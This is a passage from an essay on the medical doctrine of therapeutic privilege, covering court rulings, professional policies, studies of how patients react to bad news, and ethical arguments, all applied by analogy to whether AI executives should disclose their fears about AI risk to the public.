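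The doctor can meet this burden by showing a reasonable belief that the information would cause the patient serious physical or mental harm. The court also wanted to protect doctors treating patients who have capacity but whose ability to decide is impaired "to an appreciable degree." Its examples were people with anxiety disorders and some elderly patients who might be frightened out of fairly safe and very helpful treatment by the mention of a risk. In such cases a court weighs the benefit of the treatment, how low the risk is, and whether the patient would probably refuse because of a misunderstanding that the impairment caused and suitable help could not correct.

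Under this rule, a doctor can use an expected refusal to justify withholding a risk. For example, an old man's surgeon might recommend an operation that carries a small risk of stroke. The surgeon has no right to hide that risk if the man would understand it and decline because he would rather live with his symptoms. But the privilege might apply if he would go on believing the operation was certain to cause a stroke, however carefully the surgeon explained.

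Koh thinks this lets paternalism back in. About 10% of people in Singapore have an anxiety or depressive disorder, so the privilege could apply to a large group. She also compares it with Singapore's Mental Capacity Act, which protects a doctor who treats a patient incapable of deciding. Under the Act, making an unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity, and she reads it as requiring a complete inability to understand or weigh the information. It makes little sense to excuse a doctor for withholding information if he can prove only that the patient has a lesser impairment. This is a serious objection, particularly since such a patient has nobody to hear the risks for him.

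Singapore's parliament rewrote the general test in 2020, after doctors complained that they no longer knew how much to tell patients. Section 37 of the *Civil Law Act 1909*, in force since July 2022, again gives weight to the opinion of other doctors. But that opinion must require doctors to disclose material information and may support withholding it only where there is "reasonable justification." Under one of the statute's illustrations, a doctor's belief that hearing the risks would put a patient off a beneficial procedure does not "by itself" justify withholding them.

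The ministers who debated the change were less consistent. Tong (2020), in *Opening Speech For Second Reading Of The Civil Law (Amendment) Bill*, told parliament that doctors may not make up their patients' minds for them and then choose what to disclose. But Malay Mail (2020) reports that another minister, the surgeon Koh Poh Koon, said a doctor might withhold information from an older patient who might refuse life-saving surgery out of fear or denial, and explain the need for surgery to the family instead. Tong agreed that doctors sometimes have to "exercise some degree of therapeutic privilege."

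The privilege from Hii Chii Kok has probably survived. The explanatory statement to the Parliament of Singapore's *Civil Law (Amendment) Bill* (2020) preserves earlier case law wherever it is consistent with the new section, and the wider privilege requires an impairment as well as an expected refusal. But Tan and Gunasekaran's *Understanding Section 37's Impact on the Duty to Advise* describes "significant uncertainties" two years after the section took effect, and Kennedys' *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, a law firm's note that covers a 2025 ruling, still treats the section's interpretation as open.

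### A Dutch statute, and the courts compared

Article 448 of Book 7 of the Dutch Civil Code codifies the privilege and lets a care provider withhold information only if giving it would clearly cause the patient serious harm. The provider must first consult another care provider, must inform someone else if the patient's interests require it, and must tell the patient once the danger has passed. The consultation can still change what the patient is told, whereas under Robinson a jury reviewed the doctor's judgment after an injury.

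The courts discussed so far differ mainly in how they describe the threshold:

| Courts | Do they recognize the privilege? | Threshold | Has it ever succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | In Canterbury, a reaction that prevents a rational decision, hinders treatment or causes psychological harm | Yes, in Nishi v. Hartwell (1970), under looser wording |
| Canada | Yes, apart from Meyer Estate v Rogers | Patient "unable to cope"; some courts add reluctance | Yes, in 1982 and 1987 |
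| Britain | Yes | Disclosure "seriously detrimental" to health | One clear instance in English law, according to Mulheron |
| Australia | Yes | Danger of harm to an "unusually nervous, disturbed or volatile" patient | Yes, in Battersby v Tottman (1985), before Rogers v Whitaker |
| Singapore | Yes, and probably still under section 37 | Serious harm, or impaired decision-making where treatment is beneficial and fairly safe | Not in the rulings Kennedys discusses |

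### What the American Medical Association rejected

The American Medical Association (AMA) once had a rule much like Robinson's. Its opinion on informed consent, first issued in 1981, let doctors withhold a risk if disclosing it would pose "such an immediate and serious psychological threat" to the patient that disclosure was medically inadvisable. In 2006 the AMA deleted this exception and, in a new policy, called it "ethically unacceptable" to withhold medical information without the patient's knowledge or consent.

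The AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022) reprints the report behind the change. The association's ethics council argued that many patients want detailed information even when it is bad, and that without it they may miss treatment they need or make poorer decisions about their lives. It also warned that patients who discover a concealment may stop trusting their doctor and the profession. The council admitted that doctors know little about whether alarming news harms patients, which is the central factual claim behind the privilege.

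The new policy still leaves doctors several options. They can ask patients what they want to know, preferably before there is any bad news to give. They can respect a waiver, or give the information to someone the patient has chosen, after checking that the request is genuine. They can also disclose in stages, but a doctor who postpones part of the news must monitor the patient and have a definite plan for telling the rest. The council did not accept delay as a way to prevent a refusal or keep up the patient's hope. *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story* (O'Reilly, 2006), an article in the association's own newspaper, described the duty as disclosing everything relevant "sooner or later."

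The report lets doctors postpone full disclosure when it is "medically contraindicated," which is close to the language of the exception the association was deleting. If a doctor postpones a warning about surgery until after the surgery, the patient can't use it to decide whether to have the operation. The policy makes sense only if the treatment can wait as well, or if the patient has agreed to go ahead without hearing more. Otherwise, doctors could use delay to withhold information as they did under the old privilege.

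The AMA's current *Withholding Information from Patients* keeps the prohibition but no longer uses the term "therapeutic privilege." A 2016 revision added an explicit exception for emergencies in which the patient cannot make an informed decision, and doctors must then disclose the information once the emergency is over. The AMA updated its separate opinion on informed consent in 2024, but the opinion's list of background reports links that update to a report on handling anonymized patient data.

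### What the British regulator kept

In *Decision making and consent*, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, still allows them to withhold information in "very exceptional circumstances", when it would cause the patient serious harm. Serious harm has to be more than the patient becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing an alternative. A doctor who is thinking of withholding information should seek legal advice.

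An earlier version, quoted in Medical Protection's *Should you mention death when the risk is small*, listed only becoming upset and refusing treatment. The addition fits Montgomery's case, since she would have chosen another way to give birth.

The GMC treats delay separately. A doctor who postpones sharing some of the information should tell the patient that there is more to discuss, and must record what was left out, why, and when the patient can hear it. This is quite unlike the privilege as McLellan or the Canadian anesthetist practiced it, because their patients did not know there was anything to ask about.

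### Narrowing and rejection

An American doctor could therefore win a lawsuit over conduct that the AMA condemns. Courts may excuse a doctor for withholding information if there is good enough evidence that disclosure would have done serious harm. The AMA does not accept such evidence as a reason to withhold information secretly, but only as a reason to delay disclosure, with a plan to tell the patient the rest.

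This difference between the courts and the AMA affects how far the medical comparison can support a conclusion about AI executives. The argument's first premise, about sparing patients distress, holds under both positions. Most courts do not accept the stronger premise that a doctor may never secretly withhold a material risk from a competent patient, so anyone who uses it has to rely on the AMA.

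## Whether bad news harms patients who hear it

When the AMA's ethics council rejected the privilege in 2006, it admitted that doctors knew little about whether alarming news harms patients. There is now a fair amount of evidence, though most of it comes from people who volunteered to hear the news.

The clearest test is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who hears the news. Both groups then have the same illness or risk, so any later difference between them probably comes from hearing about it. A study that only follows people after they hear bad news cannot separate the effect of knowing about an illness from the effect of having it.

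### The risks of an operation

Kerrigan, Thevasagayam and colleagues (1993), in *Who's afraid of informed consent?*, tested the assumption that a full account of surgical risks makes patients unduly anxious. They randomly assigned 96 men awaiting hernia repair at two Sheffield hospitals to receive either a simple or a detailed sheet about possible complications, and measured their anxiety before and after with the Spielberger questionnaire, which is scored from 20 to 80. The average score rose from 33.7 to 34.8 among men who read the detailed sheet, a change that could have been due to chance. It fell from 34.6 to 32.3 among men who read the simple sheet, a change that was probably not due to chance.

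Kerrigan and colleagues concluded that detail does not significantly increase anxiety. But the two groups' anxiety scores moved about three points apart, because the simple sheet slightly reassured the men who read it and the detailed one did not. Full disclosure may therefore deprive patients of a little comfort. Hernia repair is also a routine operation, so the trial is weak evidence of how patients would react to a serious risk of paralysis or death.

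The way doctors present risks may matter as much as the amount of detail. *The effects of informed consent format on preoperative anxiety* compared three ways of informing 91 patients who were about to have a lower wisdom tooth removed. Their anxiety fell somewhat after a conversation or a written sheet, and rose after a video.

Doctors who prefer to say less can cite other findings. *Anaesthetists' and surgeons' attitudes towards informed consent in the UK* mentions a study in which up to 40% of patients felt more anxious after hearing the risks of their procedure. This finding is believable, but feeling more anxious before surgery is much less serious than the grave harm that the privilege requires.

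### Learning about a future disease

Genetic tests can deliver much worse news. *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) describes the REVEAL trial, which enrolled 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease. After a genetic counselor explained that knowing the result would bring no medical benefit, they all took a test for ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease. The researchers then randomly chose 111 of them to learn their results. The other 51 received only general information about their risk.

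Over the following year, the two groups had almost identical average scores for anxiety, depression and distress about the test. Anxiety averaged 4.5 among people who learned their results and 4.4 among those who did not, on a 63-point scale. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7 on a 60-point scale, and distress about the test averaged 6.9 and 7.5 on a 75-point scale. Green and colleagues treated five points as the smallest difference that would matter clinically.

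About half of the people who learned their results got good news, so the group's average could hide harm to the 53 who learned that they carried ε4. Six weeks later, these carriers averaged 9.4 on the distress scale, compared with 6.7 for people who had not learned their results. The gap could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference of five points at that stage. After a year, the gap was under one point.

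Thirteen people had scores high enough to trigger a safety check: three who had not learned their results, four with good results and six with bad ones. All thirteen blamed something other than the test, such as family illness or stress at work. But the six included two of the only three people in the trial who learned that they carried two copies of ε4, the worst possible result. Three people are far too few to support a conclusion, and the reassuring averages reveal little about them.

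Some people disliked not being told. Of those who did not learn their results, 16% left the trial, compared with 5% of those who learned them.

Huntington's disease is a more severe test, because almost everyone who inherits the full mutation eventually develops this fatal brain disease. Almqvist and colleagues (1999), in *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts*, surveyed testing centers around the world, which reported on 4,527 people. After getting their results, five killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 entered a psychiatric hospital, a total of 44 people, or about 1%. According to Alzforum's *Early Onset Familial AD*, the rate was 2% among those who learned that they carried the mutation, and the centers lost contact with 119 people, so the true rate could be higher.

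Some of these crises probably came from the disease rather than the news, since all five people who died already had signs of Huntington's. Using English medical records, Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022) found that patients with the disease had about nine times the odds of suicide of people without it (*Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington’s disease is increased*). Growing up in an affected family may also do harm. *High suicidal ideation in persons testing for Huntington's disease* reports frequent suicidal thoughts among people in a Swedish testing program, whether or not they carried the mutation.

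The news itself probably caused some crises too. Thirteen people without symptoms had a crisis in the first year after the test, and 11 of them had received a bad result. A child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, so if the news made no difference, we would expect only six or seven of the 13 to have had bad results. If about 2,000 of the people tested got bad results, roughly one in 180 of them had such a crisis.

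### New tests for Alzheimer's disease

Doctors can now detect signs of Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear. In *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress*, Grill, Raman and colleagues (2026) studied 3,414 healthy people aged 55 to 80 who had volunteered for a drug trial. Participants learned their APOE results and whether a brain scan had found amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease. One to three days later, staff telephoned them and measured their distress on the same 75-point scale as in REVEAL. The average score was 6.5 for people with no detectable amyloid, 8.8 for those with an intermediate amount and 10.5 for those with an elevated amount.

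The average was highest, at 14.1, among people who had both elevated amyloid and two copies of ε4. This is below 20, the score that Green and colleagues considered a possible sign of significant distress. But scores in this group varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.4. A score of 20 is only about half a standard deviation above the group's average, so a sizable minority probably reached it.

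The distress does not seem to last. *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers* (Hartz, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that gave healthy people aged 65 or over their biomarker results either within weeks or a year later. Among those with elevated amyloid, depression scores worsened by 0.7 points more in the group that heard early. The researchers considered only a change of more than four points clinically significant. But they measured depression once a year, so they could have missed distress in the first month.

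*Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results* reports little lasting distress six to nine years after a scan. In *Long-term impact of disclosing amyloid PET results*, researchers interviewed 17 people who had gone to a clinic worried about their memory. Those with positive scans recalled an initial shock but had largely adapted three years later.

The results are less reassuring for people who are already ill. *A randomized controlled trial of amyloid positron emission tomography results disclosure* followed 82 patients with mild cognitive impairment for a year and found moderate, sustained distress among them. *Emotional distress following amyloid PET result disclosure* (Kim, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied 75 people and found more distress among those with cognitive symptoms. Doctors who claim the privilege are usually treating sick patients, so these two small studies may be more relevant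 than the large ones on healthy volunteers.

### The week after a cancer diagnosis

In *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (2012), Fang and colleagues examined the records of 6,073,240 people in Sweden from 1991 to 2006. In the first week after a cancer diagnosis, patients were 12.6 times as likely to kill themselves as people without cancer, and 5.6 times as likely to die of a heart attack or another cardiovascular cause. "One has to assume that it's the psychological impact of that news," a doctor said in the Los Angeles Times' *Cancer diagnosis raises risk of heart attack and suicide, study says* (2012).

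These ratios do not show how many patients die. The suicide rate in the first week was 2.50 per 1,000 person-years, which is equivalent to 250 suicides a year among 100,000 people, or about 4.8 in one week. Dividing by 12.6 gives about 0.4 suicides among 100,000 similar people without cancer, a difference of 4.4 deaths, or about one extra death for every 23,000 patients.

The same calculation works for the other periods:

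| Cause and period after diagnosis | Relative risk | Deaths per 100,000 patients | Expected without cancer | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, first week | 12.6 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Suicide, first year | 3.1 | 60 | 19 | 41 |
| Cardiovascular, first week | 5.6 | 225 | 40 | 185 |
| Cardiovascular, first four weeks | 3.3 | 506 | 153 | 353 |

Suicide in the first week is therefore very rare, despite the high relative risk. The relative risk is lower for cardiovascular death, but many more patients die of it, with about one extra death for every 540 patients that week. If the news caused even a tenth of those extra deaths, that tenth would still outnumber the week's suicides.

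But the study compared cancer patients with people who did not have cancer, rather than with cancer patients whose doctors had withheld the diagnosis, so it did not isolate the effect of being told. Cancer makes blood clot more easily, and patients often receive the diagnosis while they are in the hospital, having surgery or already declining. Any of these could cause a heart attack in a patient who had not been told.

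For patients who died, Fang and colleagues also compared the time of death with an earlier time in the same patient's life. This removes the effect of lasting traits such as temperament, but not the effect of the cancer, which had changed in the meantime. The increase in risk was largest for cancers with a poor prognosis. Either the news or the disease could explain this, since these patients heard the worst news and were also the sickest.

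A suicide is easier to attribute to the news, because a tumor rarely leads to suicide in patients who don't know they have it. But pain or earlier depression may also contribute. A doctor who stays silent may only postpone the danger, since many patients work out the truth as they get sicker or start treatment.

Fang and Keating's *Immediate Risk of Suicide and Cardiovascular Death After a Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* supports some of these doubts. It covers 342,497 American men diagnosed between 1979 and 2004. Suicide was more common than expected in the first year after diagnosis, especially in the first three months, but the increase was no longer apparent once PSA blood tests, which find many tumors early, were in wide use. So hearing the word "cancer" does not seem to be enough to raise the risk. But the men diagnosed later generally had both milder disease and better news, so the study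 cannot separate their effects.

The danger also declines with time since diagnosis in more recent data. *Suicide, other externally caused injuries, and cardiovascular disease* covers 1,070,876 people in Japan diagnosed in 2016. Their suicide rate was 4.4 times that of the general population in the first month and 1.3 times in the second year. Cardiovascular deaths fell from 2.4 times the general rate to 1.07 times. Deaths from other external injuries also more than doubled in the first month. Some of these may have been unrecognized suicides, but they could also reflect weakness from illness or treatment.

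### Warnings that cause the problem they describe

A nocebo effect is harm that comes from expecting harm, such as a side effect that appears because a doctor warned the patient about it. In *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects*, Mondaini, Gontero and colleagues (2007) gave finasteride to 120 sexually active men with enlarged prostates, but told only some of them that the drug can cause sexual problems. The men who knew reported more sexual side effects. *The Nocebo Effect*, a summary of a guide for clinicians, gives the rates as 44% for men who had been warned and 15% for men who had not.

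The drug was the same in both groups, so the difference of 29 percentage points probably came from the warning. This study is therefore better evidence of harm from disclosure than the Swedish one. The harm was common but not serious, and some of the difference may come from reporting, because a man who has heard about a side effect is more likely to notice and mention it.

The doctor in the Australian Melleril case feared a similar but much worse reaction. He worried that if he warned his patient about eye damage, terror would make her lose her sight. The finasteride study makes his reasoning more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that such a severe reaction was likely.

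Bad news can also affect how well people think. For *The impact of knowledge of β‐amyloid PET scan result*, Karlawish, Harkins and colleagues (2025) scanned 315 healthy people aged 65 to 80 who had a close relative with Alzheimer's, and told a random half their results. Of the 315, 84 had elevated amyloid. Six weeks later, the 41 of them who knew did worse on tests of memory and thinking than the 43 who did not. They scored 0.89 points lower on the sum of four standardized tests, or about a fifth of a standard deviation per test. By six months the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

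Among Black participants with elevated amyloid, the gap was more than twice as large and remained at six months. This estimate comes from a small group, since only 84 people had elevated amyloid. Hartz and colleagues found no clear effect on thinking in their own trial. If the effect is real, it is a reason to give patients time between hearing bad news and making a decision, which staged disclosure already allows.

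### Who suffers harm, and whether doctors can tell

Most people who get bad news about their health feel worse for days or weeks and then recover. Serious harm is rare. Even among people who got bad results from tests for Huntington's disease, the testing centers knew of only about 2% who attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. This is strong evidence against the old assumption that patients in general cannot bear the truth.

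This research is much weaker evidence about the patients for whom courts keep the privilege, because researchers usually exclude them. *Worry and Anxiety in the Era of Early Diagnosis* looked at nine trials funded by the US National Institute on Aging that selected people by amyloid status, and all nine excluded people with raised anxiety, depression or suicide risk. REVEAL also set limits on anxiety and depression, though it turned away only two people for high depression scores after the blood test. Many more left on their own. Of the 301 people who took part in the first telephone interview, only 162 reached the stage where they were randomly assigned to learn their result or not. Some of the others may have realized that they did not want to know.

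Researchers have identified some signs that a person may react badly to bad news. In the Huntington's study, people were more likely to have a crisis if they were unemployed or had had psychiatric problems in the previous five years. Grill and colleagues found more distress among women, younger participants, people with a family history of Alzheimer's and people already worried about their memory. In REVEAL, people who were anxious or depressed beforehand tended to be so afterward. But anxious people would probably still be anxious a year later without the news, so this does not show that the news affected them more.

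These signs would not let a doctor predict a rare crisis with much confidence. Suppose a clinic could identify the 10% of patients at greatest risk, and that this group included half of those who would have a crisis. Among the 4,527 people tested for Huntington's, the clinic would pick about 450, of whom 22 would have a crisis. A doctor could reasonably offer all 450 extra support, which does little harm to someone who does not need it. But withholding the result from all of them would also keep it from about 430 people who could have heard it without a crisis.

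It is hard to tell how much support helps, because nearly everyone in these trials received it. REVEAL's participants had a group session and a private meeting with a counselor before the test, and staff immediately interviewed anyone whose anxiety or depression score passed a set limit. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk* reports that earlier research found no significant short-term depression or anxiety among ε4 carriers who used tests sold directly to consumers. That suggests many people can manage without a counselor, although people who buy such a test have chosen to find out.

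The same survey asked people to imagine getting a result, and they expected to feel worried and sad even if their risk was low. The researchers suspected that such answers overstate how people react. A doctor who imagines how a patient will take bad news could easily overestimate the patient's distress in the same way.

### News with no treatment and no adviser

REVEAL and the Huntington's study show that bad news can be bearable for most people even when there is no cure. But the participants had asked for the news, and it concerned their own bodies. They usually heard it from someone trained to explain it who could check on them afterward. *Dementia risk communication* cautions that results from such motivated volunteers may not apply to the general population.

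A person who reads in a headline that an AI executive fears human extinction did not ask for the news and has no one to question about it. Some people have reportedly found such warnings distressing, but none of these trials measured how people react to news they did not seek. The closest comparison is with people who bought genetic tests, but they were expecting a result.

News about AI risk would also reach everyone at once. That could make it easier to bear, because people can talk with others in the same position, or harder, because fear can spread. Studies of individual patients cannot show which is more likely. The nocebo studies do not help much either, since they concern symptoms people expect in their own bodies.

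## The ethical arguments for and against protecting people from the truth

Clinical studies can estimate how often bad news harms people, but they can't determine whether it is ethical for a doctor to hide it from someone it would harm. A patient may have a right to news that will hurt her, and a doctor may wrong her by hiding news she would have taken calmly. According to *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of*, until the late twentieth century philosophers often treated a doctor's withholding of a fatal diagnosis as a standard exception to the duty to be truthful.

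### Five ways of not telling

A doctor can leave a patient without the full truth in several ways:

- Lying: a boy in hospital in late December asks whether he will be home for Christmas. His doctor is sure he won't be, but says yes.
- Withholding: another boy talks excitedly about Christmas dinner at home. His doctor thinks this unrealistic but does not mention it.
- Giving an evasive answer: a doctor tells a man with heart failure that he has "a bit of fluid on the lungs," so as not to worry him.
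- Staged disclosure: a doctor tells a woman that her scan shows a tumor, says there is more to discuss, and arranges to go over her chances of survival the next day.
- Respecting a waiver: an anxious woman about to have a hernia repaired says she doesn't want to hear about the rare dangers of the anesthetic, so the anesthesiologist leaves them out.

The two boys and the man with heart failure come from *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*. The woman with the hernia is Ms. Chen, a fictional patient in *Withholding Information from an Anxiety-Prone Patient* (Zaleski and Waisel, 2015), which uses her case to discuss therapeutic privilege.

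Most people think lying is worse than keeping quiet. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* disputes this for cases where a doctor withholds relevant information in order to mislead. Suppose one doctor lies to a boy and another keeps the truth from a second boy, both out of kindness. Both boys end up with the same false hope. One difference is that the second boy can still ask, but that only helps a patient who suspects there is something to ask about.

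The same paper cites the philosopher Piers Benn, who thinks concealment is deceptive only if people would reasonably expect to be told. The philosopher Sissela Bok (2006) applies a similar idea to politics in *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*. She says an official who fails to reveal what citizens have every right to know is as deceptive as a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis from a patient. An executive who is worried about AI lies if he tells a reporter he isn't. If he never raises the subject, whether he deceives anyone depends on what the public can fairly expect him to disclose.

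### The argument from autonomy

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave this argument its best-known form in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979. For them, people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and without others controlling them. Applied to a hidden risk, the argument is:

1. A patient with capacity has a right to decide autonomously whether to have a treatment.
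2. She cannot do so without understanding its material risks.
3. A doctor who hides a material risk takes away that understanding.
4. So he violates her right, even if he means well.

In *Plenty to Worry About*, Bromwich describes a doctor who recommends a steroid injection for gout but doesn't mention that it commonly causes a short period of intense pain, because he fears the patient would refuse it. The patient agrees, but the doctor has controlled the decision by choosing which facts the patient could consider.

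The argument creates a strong presumption in favor of telling people the truth, but not an absolute rule. Beauchamp and Childress put respect for autonomy alongside avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly, and they do not automatically rank it above the others. Someone could accept the argument and still think preventing a death matters more.

The argument from autonomy also applies only to a patient who has a treatment to accept or refuse. A broader version is that people need the truth to make decisions about their lives, such as whether to have children or change jobs. This covers almost anyone, but it does not show who has to tell them the truth. A man who expects the stock market to crash soon does not violate his neighbor's autonomy by keeping that opinion to himself.

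### Buchanan on judging a whole life

Defenders of withholding usually reply that doctors must protect patients as well as respect their choices. The philosopher Allen Buchanan (1978), in *Medical Paternalism*, set out their reasoning in order to criticize it:

1. A doctor has a duty to prevent or minimize harm to the patient.
2. Telling this patient the truth would do her great harm.
3. So the doctor may withhold it.

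Even if the truth would harm a patient, that alone does not justify withholding it, because silence might harm her more. The doctor has to show that telling her would be worse on balance, so he needs to know what she would do with the truth. A woman with a year to live might make up with her brother or choose who will raise her children. How much she would lose by missing that chance depends on what she cares about, which medical training does not teach a doctor. Even a fear of suicide is not enough by itself to justify silence. The doctor would have to predict the suicide and also judge that it would be worse for her than living out the time she had left.

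Buchanan's objection is most convincing when a doctor hides a diagnosis or prognosis, since either can affect almost anything the patient plans. It is weaker when a doctor hides a single risk in a crisis. The Australian doctor who did not warn his suicidal patient about eye damage could reasonably think, without knowing her whole life, that she was better off alive with a risk to her sight.

Doctors also make judgments about patients' lives whenever they recommend a treatment, but a patient can correct a recommendation that misjudges what she wants. If her doctor withholds information, she has no such chance because she doesn't know about the decision.

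An executive might answer that he doesn't need to know anyone's whole life, since leaders often have to rely on averages. He might learn from an average how upset people would be, but he would learn much less about what they would do with the news. Some might vote differently or choose another career.

### Bok on trust and the deceiver's bias

Bok's *Lying* (1999, first published in 1978) has one chapter on "Lies for the public good" and another on "Lies to the sick and dying." Both concern people who deceive others for what they believe is a good purpose. Bok is suspicious of both kinds of lie, whereas Plato, who also compared doctors with rulers, did so to defend their lies.

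Doctors justified lying to the dying by saying that patients could not understand the truth, did not want it, and would suffer from it. Queensborough Community College's *Rights, Truth and Consent* summarizes Bok's replies. What patients understand depends partly on how the doctor explains it, and studies show that patients generally want to know. Doctors often overestimate the harm, and their estimates often come from their own fears. A patient may also think the truth is worth the pain, even if the doctor does not.

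Her more general argument concerns trust:

1. People can meet their shared needs only if they can mostly trust what others tell them.
2. Deceivers overestimate their own good will and their chances of escaping detection.
3. They also weigh each lie separately, and so overlook its effect on trust.
4. So they should not rely on their own judgment that a lie is justified.

Bok proposes that someone tempted to lie should first look for an honest way to achieve the same aim, then set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, and finally ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those reasons. She adds that deceivers tend to miss the damage to their own credibility, to their profession and to trust in general.

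One of her examples is the American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in May 1960. President Eisenhower authorized a spokesman to say it had been on a weather mission. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then produced a photograph of the captured pilot, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Eisenhower later called the lie his greatest regret as president and said he had not realized how much damage it would do.

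Examples like this can't show how often deception fails, because nobody knows about the lies that worked. But a person planning a lie doesn't know how often deception fails either, and if Bok is right about the bias, he will probably underestimate it. Honest people can also lose trust by being wrong, as an executive will if he predicts a catastrophe by a certain year and it doesn't happen. Because of that risk, he has good reason to say how unsure he is when he shares his view, but little reason to hide it.

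In the chapter on the public good, Bok accepts deceptive practices only if citizens can openly debate and approve them in advance. Drivers might approve of unmarked police cars, for instance. People might also agree that AI companies should keep instructions for making weapons secret. They seem less likely to agree that companies should hide whether their leaders expect a catastrophe, because they would then have little reason to trust any company's reassurances.

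### Lipkin's defense of doctors

The physician Mack Lipkin (1979), in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, a column in Newsweek, complained that the public debate had hardly heard from doctors. His case comes down to this:

1. Patients misunderstand medical terms, especially when they are anxious, so a doctor usually can't convey the whole truth.
2. Some patients are worse off for hearing more than they want or need to know.
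3. Good doctors can usually work out what a patient wants and needs.
4. So doctors should judge how much to tell, and deceiving a patient for the patient's benefit can be right.

Lipkin is right that patients can misunderstand a diagnosis. Some cancers have a cure rate of 99% and others less than 1%, yet one patient takes "cancer" to mean a curable disease and another takes it to mean a fatal one. A doctor who says the word without explaining it may give a false impression, but that is a reason to explain more. Bok's distinction between truth and truthfulness also helps, because a doctor who can't convey the whole truth can still avoid trying to mislead.

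Lipkin's claim that good doctors can read their patients is weaker, because no one can predict well who will react badly to bad news. In his best example, he didn't need to predict this. Before Lipkin could tell a philosopher that he had cancer, the man said he wanted the truth about anything except cancer, which he had watched slowly kill his mother. If Lipkin then kept quiet, he was doing what his patient had asked. But such a request is a waiver, which most opponents of the privilege already accept, so the example doesn't support deceiving patients who haven't asked to be spared the truth.

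Lipkin thought the crucial question was whether a deception was meant to benefit the patient or the doctor. He did not worry much about doctors being selfish, because their reputation and income depend on doing good work. This may be true of treatment, but a doctor can also gain from staying silent, if only by avoiding a painful conversation. If Bok is right about deceivers, the doctor is also likely to think his motives are better than they are.

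### Patients too frightened to choose

A more subtle argument defends withholding in the name of autonomy. Cave imagines a patient with a severe needle phobia who wants an operation. If the doctor mentions that a catheter will be necessary afterward, the patient will probably panic and refuse. The argument is then:

1. A person chooses freely only if she can weigh the relevant facts.
2. Terror at one fact would leave this patient unable to weigh the others.
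3. So she will choose more freely if the doctor hides that fact.

John Stuart Mill made a similar exception in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought we should only warn a man who wants to cross a possibly unsafe bridge, not force him back, unless he is too agitated to reflect. That exception lets us stop him from crossing, but it does not let us hide the danger so that he goes ahead.

The patient with the phobia would be agreeing to an operation without a catheter, when the one she will have includes it. She would then wake up, unprepared, to the thing she dreads. *How should the 'privilege' in therapeutic privilege be conceived* (2020), a reply to the Singapore court's wider privilege, recommends giving such patients time and expert support. Zaleski and Waisel would rather postpone a nonurgent operation than go ahead without discussing the risks. They also point out that Ms. Chen's fear of dying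 might be a fear of not waking up from a general anesthetic. If so, a regional anesthetic could solve the problem, but her doctors would only find that out by talking to her about the risks.

A legal argument also supports reforming the privilege rather than abolishing it. A rule about what a reasonable patient would want to know can't fit every patient, so Lord Scarman thought doctors needed an exception for those whom the usual disclosure would harm. Reformers could then define which harms count, what a doctor may withhold and whether nurses may withhold it too. The legal scholar Emily Jackson, whom Cave quotes, found the law lopsided because doctors could consider a patient's special sensitivities when deciding to stay silent, but did not have to consider her special interests when deciding what to tell her.

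Cave thinks English law no longer needs the exception. Since Montgomery, doctors have had to consider what matters to the particular patient, which gives them some room to adapt what they say. Patients can decline information, and the doctrine of necessity covers emergencies in which the patient can't decide. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects people who lack capacity because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

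The patient has a right to hear the fact about the catheter unless her phobia leaves her unable to weigh it. In that case, she lacks capacity for that one decision, and doctors must act in her best interests and involve her as far as possible. Her family can take a dispute to court. The standard for incapacity is high. In one case, a judge found that a woman with bipolar disorder could decide to have an abortion despite her paranoid thoughts, because she could still weigh enough of the other information.

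Under the Act's code of practice, doctors should not assess a patient's understanding before giving her the information, so they can hardly show that she is unable to weigh a fact she has not heard. Cave answers that consent is a continuing conversation, which a doctor need not continue once the patient clearly can't follow an important part of it. That does not help much with a patient who is calm until she hears the terrible fact. Cave accepts that the exception might be useful if the law could not otherwise protect such patients.

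Her argument also does little for a patient who could cope mentally with the truth but might have a heart attack on hearing it. She thinks an English court today would probably not excuse the doctors in Nishi's case. She argues that excusing them would create a wide exception for anyone prone to stress, and perhaps even a duty to keep such people uninformed. This is the hardest of her conclusions to accept, because capacity law does not protect a patient whose only risk is physical.

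Cave adds that other professions have no such exception. A barrister must tell a client that he may lose his case even if the news will cause a breakdown, and a professor cannot hide a disastrous mark from a fragile student. An executive who claims the privilege is therefore claiming an exception that lawyers and professors do not have.

### A right not to know

Some people would rather not hear a truth that they could bear. If people may decide what to learn about their own lives, a doctor should not force the information on them. English law now lets patients decline information, although they must still understand the basic nature of the treatment. Cave contrasts this with a 2011 North Carolina law that made doctors display and describe an ultrasound image of the fetus before an abortion. A federal appeals court held that the law violated the doctors' freedom of expression.

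But only the person concerned can exercise this right. A doctor who assumes that a patient would rather not know is only guessing. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* uses the ethicist Roger Higgs's hypothetical example of an accountant who does not mention that his client is bankrupt, assuming the client would rather not know.

A doctor can ask a patient in private what she wants to know, but someone who warns the public can't ask each listener, so the warning will reach people who would have declined it. This is a real drawback of speaking publicly. However, staying silent keeps the belief from everyone who wants to hear it, and people can skip an article more easily than they can discover a belief that nobody has published.

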